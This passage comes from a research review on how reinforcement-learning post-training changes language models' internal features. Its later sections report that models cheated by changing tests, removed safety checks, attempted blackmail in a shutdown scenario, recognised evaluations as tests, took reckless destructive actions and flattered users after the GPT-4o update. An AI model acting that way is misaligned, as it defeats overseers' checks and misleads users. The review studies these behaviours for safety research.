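These results are evidence against training having added many new directions, but it could still have added a few. The autoencoder leaves about 52 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a new direction could lie in that part. It also learned its features from the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, so it could easily miss a feature that becomes active only halfway through a solution. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark, with target features known in advance, to test whether reinforcement learning can create new features. This would be a much more direct test, but the paper reports no results from it.

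### A gain in answer format

In these experiments, a reply earned a reward only if its answer was correct and appeared in the required format, either between a pair of answer tags or in a LaTeX box. Du and colleagues therefore measured strict accuracy, the share of replies with a correct answer in the required format; lenient accuracy, the share with a correct answer in any format; and the tag rate, the share that used the required format.

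To test whether the strengthened features matter, the researchers added those features' directions, multiplied by a strength α, to the base model's residual stream at layer 27.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Base, steered with α = 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Base, steered with α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Base, steered with α = 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
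| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering at the best strength did about as well as training, and random directions did not produce the same peak. Du and colleagues report that steering recovered around 80 per cent of the gain, but their figures for strict accuracy work out to more than 100 per cent.

Most of that gain comes from formatting. Strict accuracy roughly equals lenient accuracy multiplied by the tag rate. If training had raised the tag rate to 0.533 and left lenient accuracy at 0.275, strict accuracy would have risen to about 0.147, which accounts for 87 per cent of the rise that this formula gives. The published confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems. On lenient grading, the base model therefore solved 33, the steered model 40 and the trained model 37, and differences that small could be due to chance. In one case the base model correctly got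 7 but left off the tag, while the trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added it.

The reward partly explains how much the formatting features drifted. If the checker had accepted the last number in a reply, training would not have rewarded the wrapper, and these features might have drifted much less.

Longer training seems to have improved the reasoning too. Progress had stalled because the learning rate was falling on a schedule, so Du and colleagues restarted training and ran 2,000 more steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the base model, and the tag rate reached 0.983. If this test also had 120 problems, the trained model solved 49 and the base model 36, which is suggestive but not conclusive. About 86 per cent of the feature strengthening had happened within the first 50 steps, mostly in formatting features, so a short experiment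 would largely miss any slower change in reasoning.

Adding worked examples to the prompt is another way to estimate what the base model could already do. On GSM8K, the set of school problems, the examples raised a base model's accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, almost the 0.760 that the trained model reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy from 0.360 to 0.452, only about a third of the gain from training, which raised it to 0.614.

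### Arithmetic features that stay active

Du and colleagues also identified a small set of features that seem to carry out arithmetic. They selected features that met four conditions, including strong activity in the base model's rare correct solutions. Removing these features from the trained model reduced lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than 0.01. Removing the arithmetic features had little effect on general knowledge questions or logic puzzles, so the damage was fairly specific to math.

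The base model already used these features, so they are not new. Forcing them on in the base model raised accuracy by at most 0.06, whereas training raised it by about 0.34. The features stay active while the trained model writes a solution, but gradually fade in the base model.

Training may have created a new combination by building a connection that sustains the features. But the trained model also writes out its steps differently, and that text might keep reactivating an unchanged mechanism. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the base and trained models the same half-finished solution, written by the trained model. If the features stayed active in the base model too, the text would be enough to explain the difference.

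The drift was moderately similar across algorithms. Du and colleagues compared GRPO, a stronger GRPO configuration, REINFORCE and RLOO, which scores each sample against the average of the others. The rank correlation between two runs' drifts averaged 0.42 and was positive for every pair. GRPO and REINFORCE overlapped more in the features they weakened most (0.61) than in those they strengthened most (0.28). All four methods are on-policy and rewarded the same wrapper, so we can't infer from their similarity what DPO would do. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, formatting features again grew most, but the ablations were inconclusive.

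### Few new features, and what amplifying them proves

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, reached a similar conclusion with crosscoders. They took two Qwen base models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and trained one copy of each by SFT and another by reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics data. Most features were shared with the base model in both cases, but SFT produced many features specific to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few. Even the low count for reinforcement learning may be too high, because their crosscoders use the size penalty that can make a shared feature look new.

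Although the training data was mathematical, the reinforcement-learning models also improved on several tests of general knowledge. To explain this, Shi and colleagues collected questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. They kept the features that were more active in the trained model on all five tests, which left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. Setting these features to zero in the trained models made 14 to 46 per cent of the correct answers wrong. Setting them to a fixed high value in the base models corrected 12.5 to 56 per cent of the wrong ones.

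Those percentages need a baseline, but the main results include no comparison with randomly chosen features. The base model had failed every question in the second test, so no intervention could lower its score. On questions with four options, an intervention that only made the model answer at random would correct a quarter of them. Several of the gains are not far from that, but the 56 per cent on science questions is harder to explain by random answering.

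Shi and colleagues infer that the base model has the relevant upstream circuitry but does not normally activate it. Their intervention can't establish this, because setting a feature by hand bypasses whatever would ordinarily turn it on. If the answers improve, the later layers can use the feature, but the earlier layers may still be unable to produce it at the right moment, and reinforcement learning could have built that ability. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, scaled up selected components in models that had already finished training, which improved their reasoning, so a gain from amplifying something does not show that training amplified it.

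### Whether training extends what a model can solve

Other researchers have approached the question through behaviour alone. Their usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. If training raises the success rate for one attempt (pass@1) but not for 256 (pass@256), it has made correct answers more frequent without increasing the number of problems the model can solve within 256 attempts.

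According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RLVR often improved pass@1 while coverage at large k stayed the same or shrank. Du and colleagues' results fit that account. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed when it always chose the most probable token, but solved after training. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once and succeeded on 23.5 per cent of its attempts. Because the base model could already solve these problems, they could show only that training made success more reliable, not whether it made harder problems solvable.

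*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that, in one model family and on two mathematics benchmarks, the losses occur on problems the base model solves only occasionally. Repeated attempts help most on such problems, so a trained model can score higher on its first try yet be less useful to someone who can check many answers.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports the opposite view by following individual problems instead of the total. Under ordinary RLVR, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, both in a mathematics validation set and in a separate benchmark. It also became unable to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains as training went on. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model becomes able to solve new problems. When the researchers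 restricted updates to the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

Longer training can also extend coverage, though not on every task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes results from ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, in which coverage kept expanding on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others. It suggests that findings often conflict because base models differ in how well they already suit the task.

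Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, combined behavioural and internal measurements of 13 RLVR checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, the latter a gain of three problems out of 128. The first checkpoint came from step 200 of training, so neither starting score measures the model's performance before RLVR.

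They then planted mistakes in correct solutions, for instance by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect them from activations later in the solution. For that kind of mistake, the probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but near chance at the reasoning steps. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that much of the change is in how an answer is presented. These results don't rule out that the model learned to act on its record of a mistake, because it could do so without that record becoming easier to read.

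Neither side of this dispute can establish what happened to the features. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time, so a problem it never solves in testing may still be within its reach. Training can also make a problem solvable without adding a new direction. Suppose a solution takes five steps, and the base model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It will succeed once in 100,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 80 per cent, the model will succeed about a third of the time, even though the base model could already perform every step.

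### How problem difficulty affects training

If GRPO trained directly on this five-step problem in groups of 16 attempts, only about one group in 6,000 would contain a correct solution, and it would get no signal from the rest. On a problem that needs only two of the steps, about 15 per cent of groups would contain one. Practice on shorter problems could therefore help the model solve longer ones often enough to learn from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* starts from the same difficulty and argues that a curriculum can overcome it.

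*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests how problem difficulty affects training in two Qwen mathematics models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers sorted problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts. Medium-difficulty problems produced the largest gains, easy ones produced smaller but steady gains, and hard ones produced the smallest. Training on only the easy and medium problems worked better than training on the full dataset, which included the hard ones.

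Training on one problem at a time suggested why. Some hard problems improved the model, but many made it much worse, sometimes worse than before training. When the model earned a reward on a hard problem, it had often reached the right answer by a shortcut. For one geometry problem, it wrote 40 in a box with no reasoning, and the checker accepted it. Du and colleagues saw something similar in a heavily trained model, whose replies to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. On problems outside the training set, it still wrote solutions of normal length.

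The difficulty study also reports "new" reasoning features. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the finished model's activations at layer 16 and applied it to models trained on each group of problems. They counted a feature as emerging if its activity became more concentrated on words associated with reasoning, and if this increase was much larger with one group of problems than with the others. By this rule, 5 features emerged with easy problems, 4 with medium and 35 with hard.

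None of these 44 features is necessarily a new direction. Each could have been active in the base model on other words, or more weakly on the same ones, so the rule detects at most a change in how the model uses a feature. Having more of these features also doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Hard problems produced by far the most of them but gave the worst results, and many of the features they strengthened respond to surface details, such as the letters that name points in a diagram.

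Hard problems became more useful for training when the researchers reversed them, supplying the answer and asking for one of the numbers in the question. Training on the reversed problems instead of the originals raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent, or from one to four of its 30 problems, and on MinervaMath from 15.8 to 26.5 per cent. Each original could yield several reversed versions, so some of the improvement may come from having more training examples. Still, the result fits the idea that the model learns best from problems it can sometimes solve.

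### From mathematics to human preferences

All of this evidence comes from RLVR, mostly on mathematics and mostly in Qwen models. Much less comparable work exists on preference training, and it uses judgements from AI instead of people. Sinha and colleagues found that most of the base model's features survived all six of their preference algorithms, but the faults in their crosscoders make this weak evidence.

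*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) instead trains an adapter to steer features from an existing sparse autoencoder, using SimPO on UltraFeedback. If such an adapter matches ordinary preference training, changing the strength of existing features is enough to produce the behaviour. But the adapter cannot create new directions, so its success would not show that ordinary training creates none.

The evidence that training puts existing mechanisms to new use is probably strongest for refusals and toxic language. Qi and colleagues found that a base model usually completes a refusal when given the opening words, and Lee and colleagues found that toxic value vectors were almost unchanged after DPO. Neither finding rules out new connections that determine when the model refuses or avoids an insult. Some of the chat-specific features that Minder and colleagues found may also be new, since they passed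 tests designed to catch features that only appear new, but SFT may have produced them.

The results on problem difficulty are less likely to carry over to RLHF. A reward model usually gives different scores to different replies, so a prompt provides a training signal even when none of the sampled replies is good. The policy can then improve through a series of slightly better replies, without sampling a fully correct one first. RLHF might then build new combinations gradually where a right-or-wrong reward would provide no signal, or it might only strengthen whatever style the reward model prefers.

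Researchers could investigate this by applying Fixed-SAE Track to checkpoints from a PPO run against a reward model fitted to human judgements. They would need to include activations from the replies as well as the prompts. They could also train a second autoencoder only on the base model's activations. If it reconstructed those activations well but repeatedly missed the same component of the trained model's activations on identical text, that component would be a good candidate for a new direction.

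## Evidence from production training runs

Most of the experiments so far used small open models, because outsiders can train and inspect them. Developers can do the same with the models they deploy, since they have the weights and the checkpoints from each stage of training. OpenAI and Anthropic have published work on the internals of such models, but little of it isolates the effects of policy optimisation. Some of it describes a finished model, and some compares a finished model with its base version or with a copy altered by SFT. The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of reinforcement learning comes from a Claude model that Anthropic deliberately trained in a way that led it to cheat.

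### Persona features in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, whose weights they could access because they work at OpenAI. They first showed that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model and applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. They measured how much each feature's average activation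 rose on 44 test questions. They then steered the original chat model with each of 1,000 features whose activation had risen, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.

The most effective feature for steering the model's behavior is the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it activates mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on prompts that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a cartoonish villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them behave better. Among the models examined, a rise in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

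Wang and colleagues infer that GPT-4o learned many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. A bad character makes bad advice more probable, so fine-tuning on bad advice can reduce the loss by activating that character, which also brings out its other habits. Fine-tuning would then be reusing an existing mechanism, but the autoencoder can't show whether it also added new directions, because the autoencoder learned its features from the base model.

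The causal evidence is good but incomplete, because subtracting a direction for villainy might reduce villainous answers regardless of their cause. A more exact test would reset the feature to its average pre-fine-tuning level and measure how much of the misalignment disappears. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test in reverse on toxic neurons.

The feature also became substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad.

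Outside researchers can't repeat these measurements on GPT-4o, but they have looked for the same pattern in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning on misaligned data. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception grew stronger, while features for safety and for the assistant's identity grew weaker. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) strengthens the claim that the personas existed before the misaligned fine-tuning. It extracted persona directions before any misaligned version of the model existed, and used random sets of directions of the same size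 as a control.

### Rewarding bad answers

All of these feature comparisons were made after supervised fine-tuning on written examples. Wang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and on a "helpful-only" version trained without safety data. Another language model graded the answers, rewarding inaccurate ones in some runs and accurate ones in others. Rewarding inaccurate answers made the models broadly misaligned in many of the domains tested, and the effect was stronger in the helpful-only version. But after supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, GPT-4o and its helpful-only counterpart were about equally misaligned.

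The reward was a single number per answer, which carries very little information compared with a dataset of bad advice, where every sentence can show a bad character's style. Because this was still enough to change the model, the researchers suggest that the reward drew on a representation the model already had.

In on-policy training, the policy's own samples supply the rest of the information. For example, suppose a policy plays a villain in one reply out of 1,000 and is always wrong when it does, while 5 per cent of its other replies are wrong. Villains then make up about 2 per cent of its wrong replies. If training eliminated the correct replies and left the relative frequencies of the wrong ones unchanged, the policy would play the villain about 20 times as often as before. If the helpful-only model already plays villains more often, it should end up more misaligned, which is what happened.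 SFT on fixed examples depends less on what the model would have written, so the starting model should matter less.

Nobody has yet confirmed the persona account with the internals of the o3-mini models. Wang and colleagues judged these models by their answers and written reasoning. The original o3-mini often reasoned about how ChatGPT should respond, while models rewarded for inaccuracy sometimes mentioned another character instead, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". This fits the account, but the autoencoder and steering experiments used GPT-4o after supervised fine-tuning.

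A further experiment more closely resembles an accident that could happen in production. The team trained a model from the o3-mini family on programming tasks with a grader that did not detect when the model changed the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80 per cent of the time with this grader and almost never with a stricter one. It scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but it became more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it couldn't access, and to remove safety checks that interfered with its objective.

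To study internal changes, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on transcripts of cheating. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model than in one trained on honest transcripts, although both scored zero on the main test. The feature may therefore give early warning. However, this evidence comes from a model trained to imitate cheating, not from the one that discovered it through reward. Running the same comparison on o3-mini before and after reinforcement learning would show whether learning from reward changes the same features as imitation.

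OpenAI also found unplanned misalignment in one of its own models, a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. It had built this model by removing refusals from the training data and then training the model against a reward model to answer every request. Before any fine-tuning on bad data, 7 per cent of the model's answers to the test questions counted as misaligned. About half of those recommended suicide to people who had asked harmless questions about problems in their lives. Wang and colleagues think this tendency generalised from the helpful-only training, but they base this explanation only on the model's behaviour and can't say which part of the training was responsible.

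### A Claude model that learned to cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that had learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments. Gurnee and colleagues later examined the model's internals at four points in training (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

The first checkpoint was a clean baseline. For the second, Anthropic fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents that described particular ways to cheat on coding tasks. For the third, it trained the model with reinforcement learning in production coding environments. The model began to cheat on a large fraction of the tasks, and it also misbehaved in ways that the rewards had not directly encouraged. For the last checkpoint, Anthropic applied RLHF safety training. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when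 it worked as an agent on coding tasks.

Those results all concern behaviour. To look inside, Gurnee and colleagues used a new tool, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists words that an activation tends to make the model say, either at once or later in the text. The logit lens does something similar, but it works poorly in earlier layers, which represent information differently from the last one. The J-lens corrects for this with a matrix:

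J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t alters the final layer at the same or a later position t′. The researchers averaged it over many positions and 1,000 prompts. They then turned any activation h_ℓ into a list of words:

readout = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding, and norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before it. Averaging over many texts matters because a direction may lead to "fake" in one sentence for reasons specific to that sentence. A direction that makes "fake" more probable across many texts more plausibly represents the concept. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

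The researchers gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function without mentioning a test, and half showed a test the code had to pass. They forced the reply to begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the top ten readouts at that token. These words almost never appeared in the baseline. They were already common after training on the synthetic documents, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made them more common, and RLHF then made them less common but did not eliminate them.

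This evidence is rare because it comes from one internal measure taken before and after policy optimisation in production environments, and again after RLHF. It suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened something already learned through imitation. The partial decline after RLHF resembles the suppression of toxic language in smaller models.

However, the documents were about cheating, so the words may partly reflect that subject. The feature that Sheshadri and colleagues found in their Llama model raised the same concern. RLHF adds a second problem, because the J-lens measures what a model is disposed to say. A model trained to sound trustworthy may be less disposed to say "fraud", whether or not it has become less likely to cheat. Researchers could address both concerns by ablating the word directions at each checkpoint and counting how often the model cheats. If the directions contribute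 to cheating, ablation should reduce it, especially in the model that has just finished coding practice. A run of reinforcement learning without the documents would also show the effect of reward alone.

### How post-training changed what Claude represents

Gurnee and colleagues also compared a production Claude model with its base version. In one prompt, the user said they had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and that the pain had gone. When the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg, the production model's readout partway through the user's sentence contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a standard 1,000 mg dose, it contained "safely" and "safe". The base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels" in both cases.

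The two models gave similar replies to the prompts in this comparison, so they differ mainly in when they represent a reaction. In nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked highly in both models while they wrote the reply. In the finished model, these words more often ranked highly while it was still reading the user's message. The researchers suggest that because the model no longer has to predict what the user will write during post-training, it can use the positions in the user's message to prepare its reply. If so, SFT that trains only on the assistant's replies might produce the change as readily as reinforcement learning.

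Other differences concern the assistant's own conduct. Gurnee and colleagues asked the base model and the finished model to copy a sentence while not thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied it perfectly, and the concept appeared in both models' readouts. But words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent of trials with the finished model and 17 per cent with the base model, and "damn" appeared in 82 and 30 per cent. Neither appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively read this as a trace of self-monitoring, but acknowledge that the words may be a response to the instruction, not to the failure to suppress the concept.

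The readouts depend on both the activations and the matrix J, and post-training can change either. An activation might stay the same while later layers become more likely to turn it into a warning. Reading each model's activations with both models' matrices would separate changes in the activations from changes in J. The comparison also covers everything Anthropic did after pretraining, so it can't show that RLHF caused the changes.

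Another experiment comes closer to the evidence that attribution requires, although it used SFT. The researchers took 10,000 unfinished transcripts from Claude Haiku 4.5 working on tasks from production training environments. They added to each transcript a question inviting the model to reflect and a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles, then trained the model only on the reflections. Afterwards it behaved more honestly in tests that never asked it to reflect, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in its readouts. The researchers then ablated the directions for those words in both the original and the trained model. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

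| Test | Before training | Before, ablated | After training | After, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting a fabricated software bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Disclosing a deceptive instruction | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, ablation reduced the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so most of the gain depended on these directions. On the second, the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, because ablation also made the original model worse. Ablating only the trained model would have exaggerated how much of its improvement depended on these directions. The same comparison would work for a stage of RLHF.

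Anthropic published invited comments from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One contributor, Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the original paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He is convinced that the lens gives access to a kind of working memory. He would like to use it to audit Google's Gemini models, mainly to generate hypotheses, and expects many false positives. None of the four claims he assesses is about what post-training changed, and testing that in Claude would require Anthropic's checkpoints.

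### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic's system cards, which report how a model was tested before release, now draw on interpretability. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has a section on "white-box" investigations, which use the model's internals. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists three tools in its alignment assessment: sparse autoencoder features; attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to a particular output; and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

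Researchers can use such tools to check whether a model behaves well because it has recognised a test. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional situation in which an assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then ablated the directions for words such as "fictional" and "simulation". After this, the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. In most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test accounts for only part of its good behaviour. Ablating the directions for equally active but unrelated words would show how much of the effect came simply from disturbing the model.

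According to a summary on the website allthings.how, Anthropic reported that a similar intervention on Opus 4.7 increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Training might explain the larger increase, but successive Claude models can differ in pretraining, data and rewards at once, so comparing two releases can't identify the cause.

The same limit applies to features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on one snapshot from post-training. Its features include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Such features could help an auditor understand a particular incident, but all of them could have come from pretraining, where the data includes many stories about manipulation and guilt. Anthropic could apply the same dictionary to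 earlier checkpoints, as Du and colleagues did with their small Qwen model, to see which features reinforcement learning had made more active.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If the activations do represent the actions as violations, teaching the model to recognise violations would not solve the problem. The finding doesn't show whether training rewarded such actions or merely failed to discourage them.

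Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the models that grade Claude's behaviour come largely from the same family and so may share its assumptions. It also argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognises a test. Independent testers can examine behaviour, as the research organisation METR did for the models in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). In that card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving the models' conduct in cybersecurity evaluations.

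### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which a change to the reward seems to have gone wrong in a deployed system. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company promised changes to training and to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation.

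OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of users' stored memories, and a new reward based on whether ChatGPT users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial alone. In an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreement.

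Changes that look safe when tested separately can fail together. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of two new signals favours the flattering reply by 0.6. The candid reply still leads by 0.4 with either new signal alone, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 with both. If the reference model gives the two replies equal probability and β is 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy gives the flattering reply a probability of almost zero under the main reward alone, 1.8 per cent with one new signal, and 88 per cent with both. This calculation is only an illustration, because real training wouldn't reach this optimum and not every change in the update was a reward.

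OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results.

Comparing GPT-4o's internals before and after the April update might have helped in two ways. First, it might have revealed a change that nobody had thought to test for. Wang and colleagues did something similar by ranking GPT-4o's features by how much their activation had increased on the fine-tuning data, without using the misalignment questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. A similar list for the April update might have led an analyst to notice features for flattery or for validating strong emotions. But the update was far broader than fine-tuning on a few thousand examples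 of bad advice, and testers had already noticed changes in tone and style, so the activation of many harmless features would probably have increased too. OpenAI could have used earlier updates to GPT-4o to estimate how much features normally shift, though it had released only a handful of major ones.

The model's internals might also have shown whether it had become worse at recognising users' mistakes or still recognised them as well as before but corrected them less often. Minder and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 that fires when a user asserts something false. If GPT-4o has a similar feature, OpenAI could have compared its activation in the old and new versions on identical messages. Unchanged activation would suggest that the new version still recognised mistakes, and researchers could then have tested whether strengthening the feature made it correct people again. A general "agreement"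 feature would have been less useful, because Fein and colleagues found that a single direction in reward models couldn't separate agreement with correct users from agreement with mistaken ones.

Neither comparison would have shown that the thumbs-up reward was the cause. To show that, OpenAI would have needed to train the full update without that reward and compare the result with the released model, both in behaviour and internally. It already tests adjustments independently before combining them, so testing the combined model with one removed at a time would be a modest extension, though the extra training would be expensive.

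OpenAI might also have caught the problem without looking inside the model. Anyone with both versions can calculate how the probabilities of fixed pairs of candid and flattering replies have changed. In the invented example, one new signal reduces the log-odds of candour from 10 to 4. That drop is a strong warning, even though flattery would still appear in fewer than one reply in fifty. But someone at OpenAI would have had to decide beforehand to measure sycophancy, whereas a ranking of changed features might have suggested sycophancy as something to measure.

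## What interpretability must show about a deployed system

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. For a chat assistant, the system includes the weights as served, a system prompt, tools that bring in text from websites and files, and filters that can block a request or a reply. Conversations may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the developer replaces the weights from time to time. An interpretability study usually covers one copy of the weights and a limited set of prompts, so its findings may not hold for the deployed system.

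Even the weights may differ, because developers often store them at lower precision for deployment to make the model cheaper to run. In a simplified example, a 4-bit format has 16 values spaced evenly from −0.1 to 0.1, about 0.013 apart. A training update of 0.0001 usually disappears in the rounding, but in about one weight in 130 it changes which value the weight rounds to, and the stored weight jumps by the full 0.013. Over many weights, these jumps roughly make up for the lost updates. A shift spread across thousands of weights, like the one DPO produced in GPT-2, should therefore survive with some added noise, but a mechanism that depends on the exact values of a few weights might not. It is safest to repeat the causal tests on the deployed weights.

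The system prompt alters activations throughout the conversation, so a feature for flattery may behave differently when that prompt tells the model to be warm. A tool can return a web page in which a stranger has planted instructions, a case that a study of ordinary requests would not include. Filters instead change which replies reach users. If a model writes a dangerous reply in one conversation in 1,000 and a filter catches 99 per cent of them, a dangerous reply reaches the user in one conversation in 100,000. That estimate is too low if the model starts writing dangerous replies of a kind that the filter's developers did not foresee.

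Safety also depends more on the model's internals as the model moves towards release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it can't yet count on the model's alignment. Once more people have access, alignment and system-level controls matter more. A mistaken finding about the internals could therefore do more harm after release than in the sandbox.

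### Causal effects in real conversations

A mechanism that controls a model's answers to a researcher's prompts may have little effect on its answers in ordinary use. Some of the best causal evidence on production models comes from Anthropic's ablations in Claude, which changed how often the models behaved dishonestly or attempted blackmail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) points out that simple steering worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises tests. Researchers can influence a production model without a detailed account of its circuits, but these experiments used scenarios written for testing rather than ordinary use.

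A more relevant test would draw a random sample of real conversations, with users' permission, and run the served model on them with and without the mechanism. The sample would have to be large. If a model misleads users in one conversation in 1,000 and ablation halves that rate, 10,000 conversations would give about 10 cases against 5, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 conversations, the expected counts are 100 and 50, which is much more convincing. In long conversations, the user's recorded next message may no longer make sense once the ablated model gives a different reply, so researchers must either compare one reply at a time or simulate the user.

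Neither OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4o nor Anthropic's on Claude tested a mechanism this way. Even a clear result would show only that the mechanism contributes to the behaviour, since other mechanisms may be able to produce it too.

### What the method leaves unexplained

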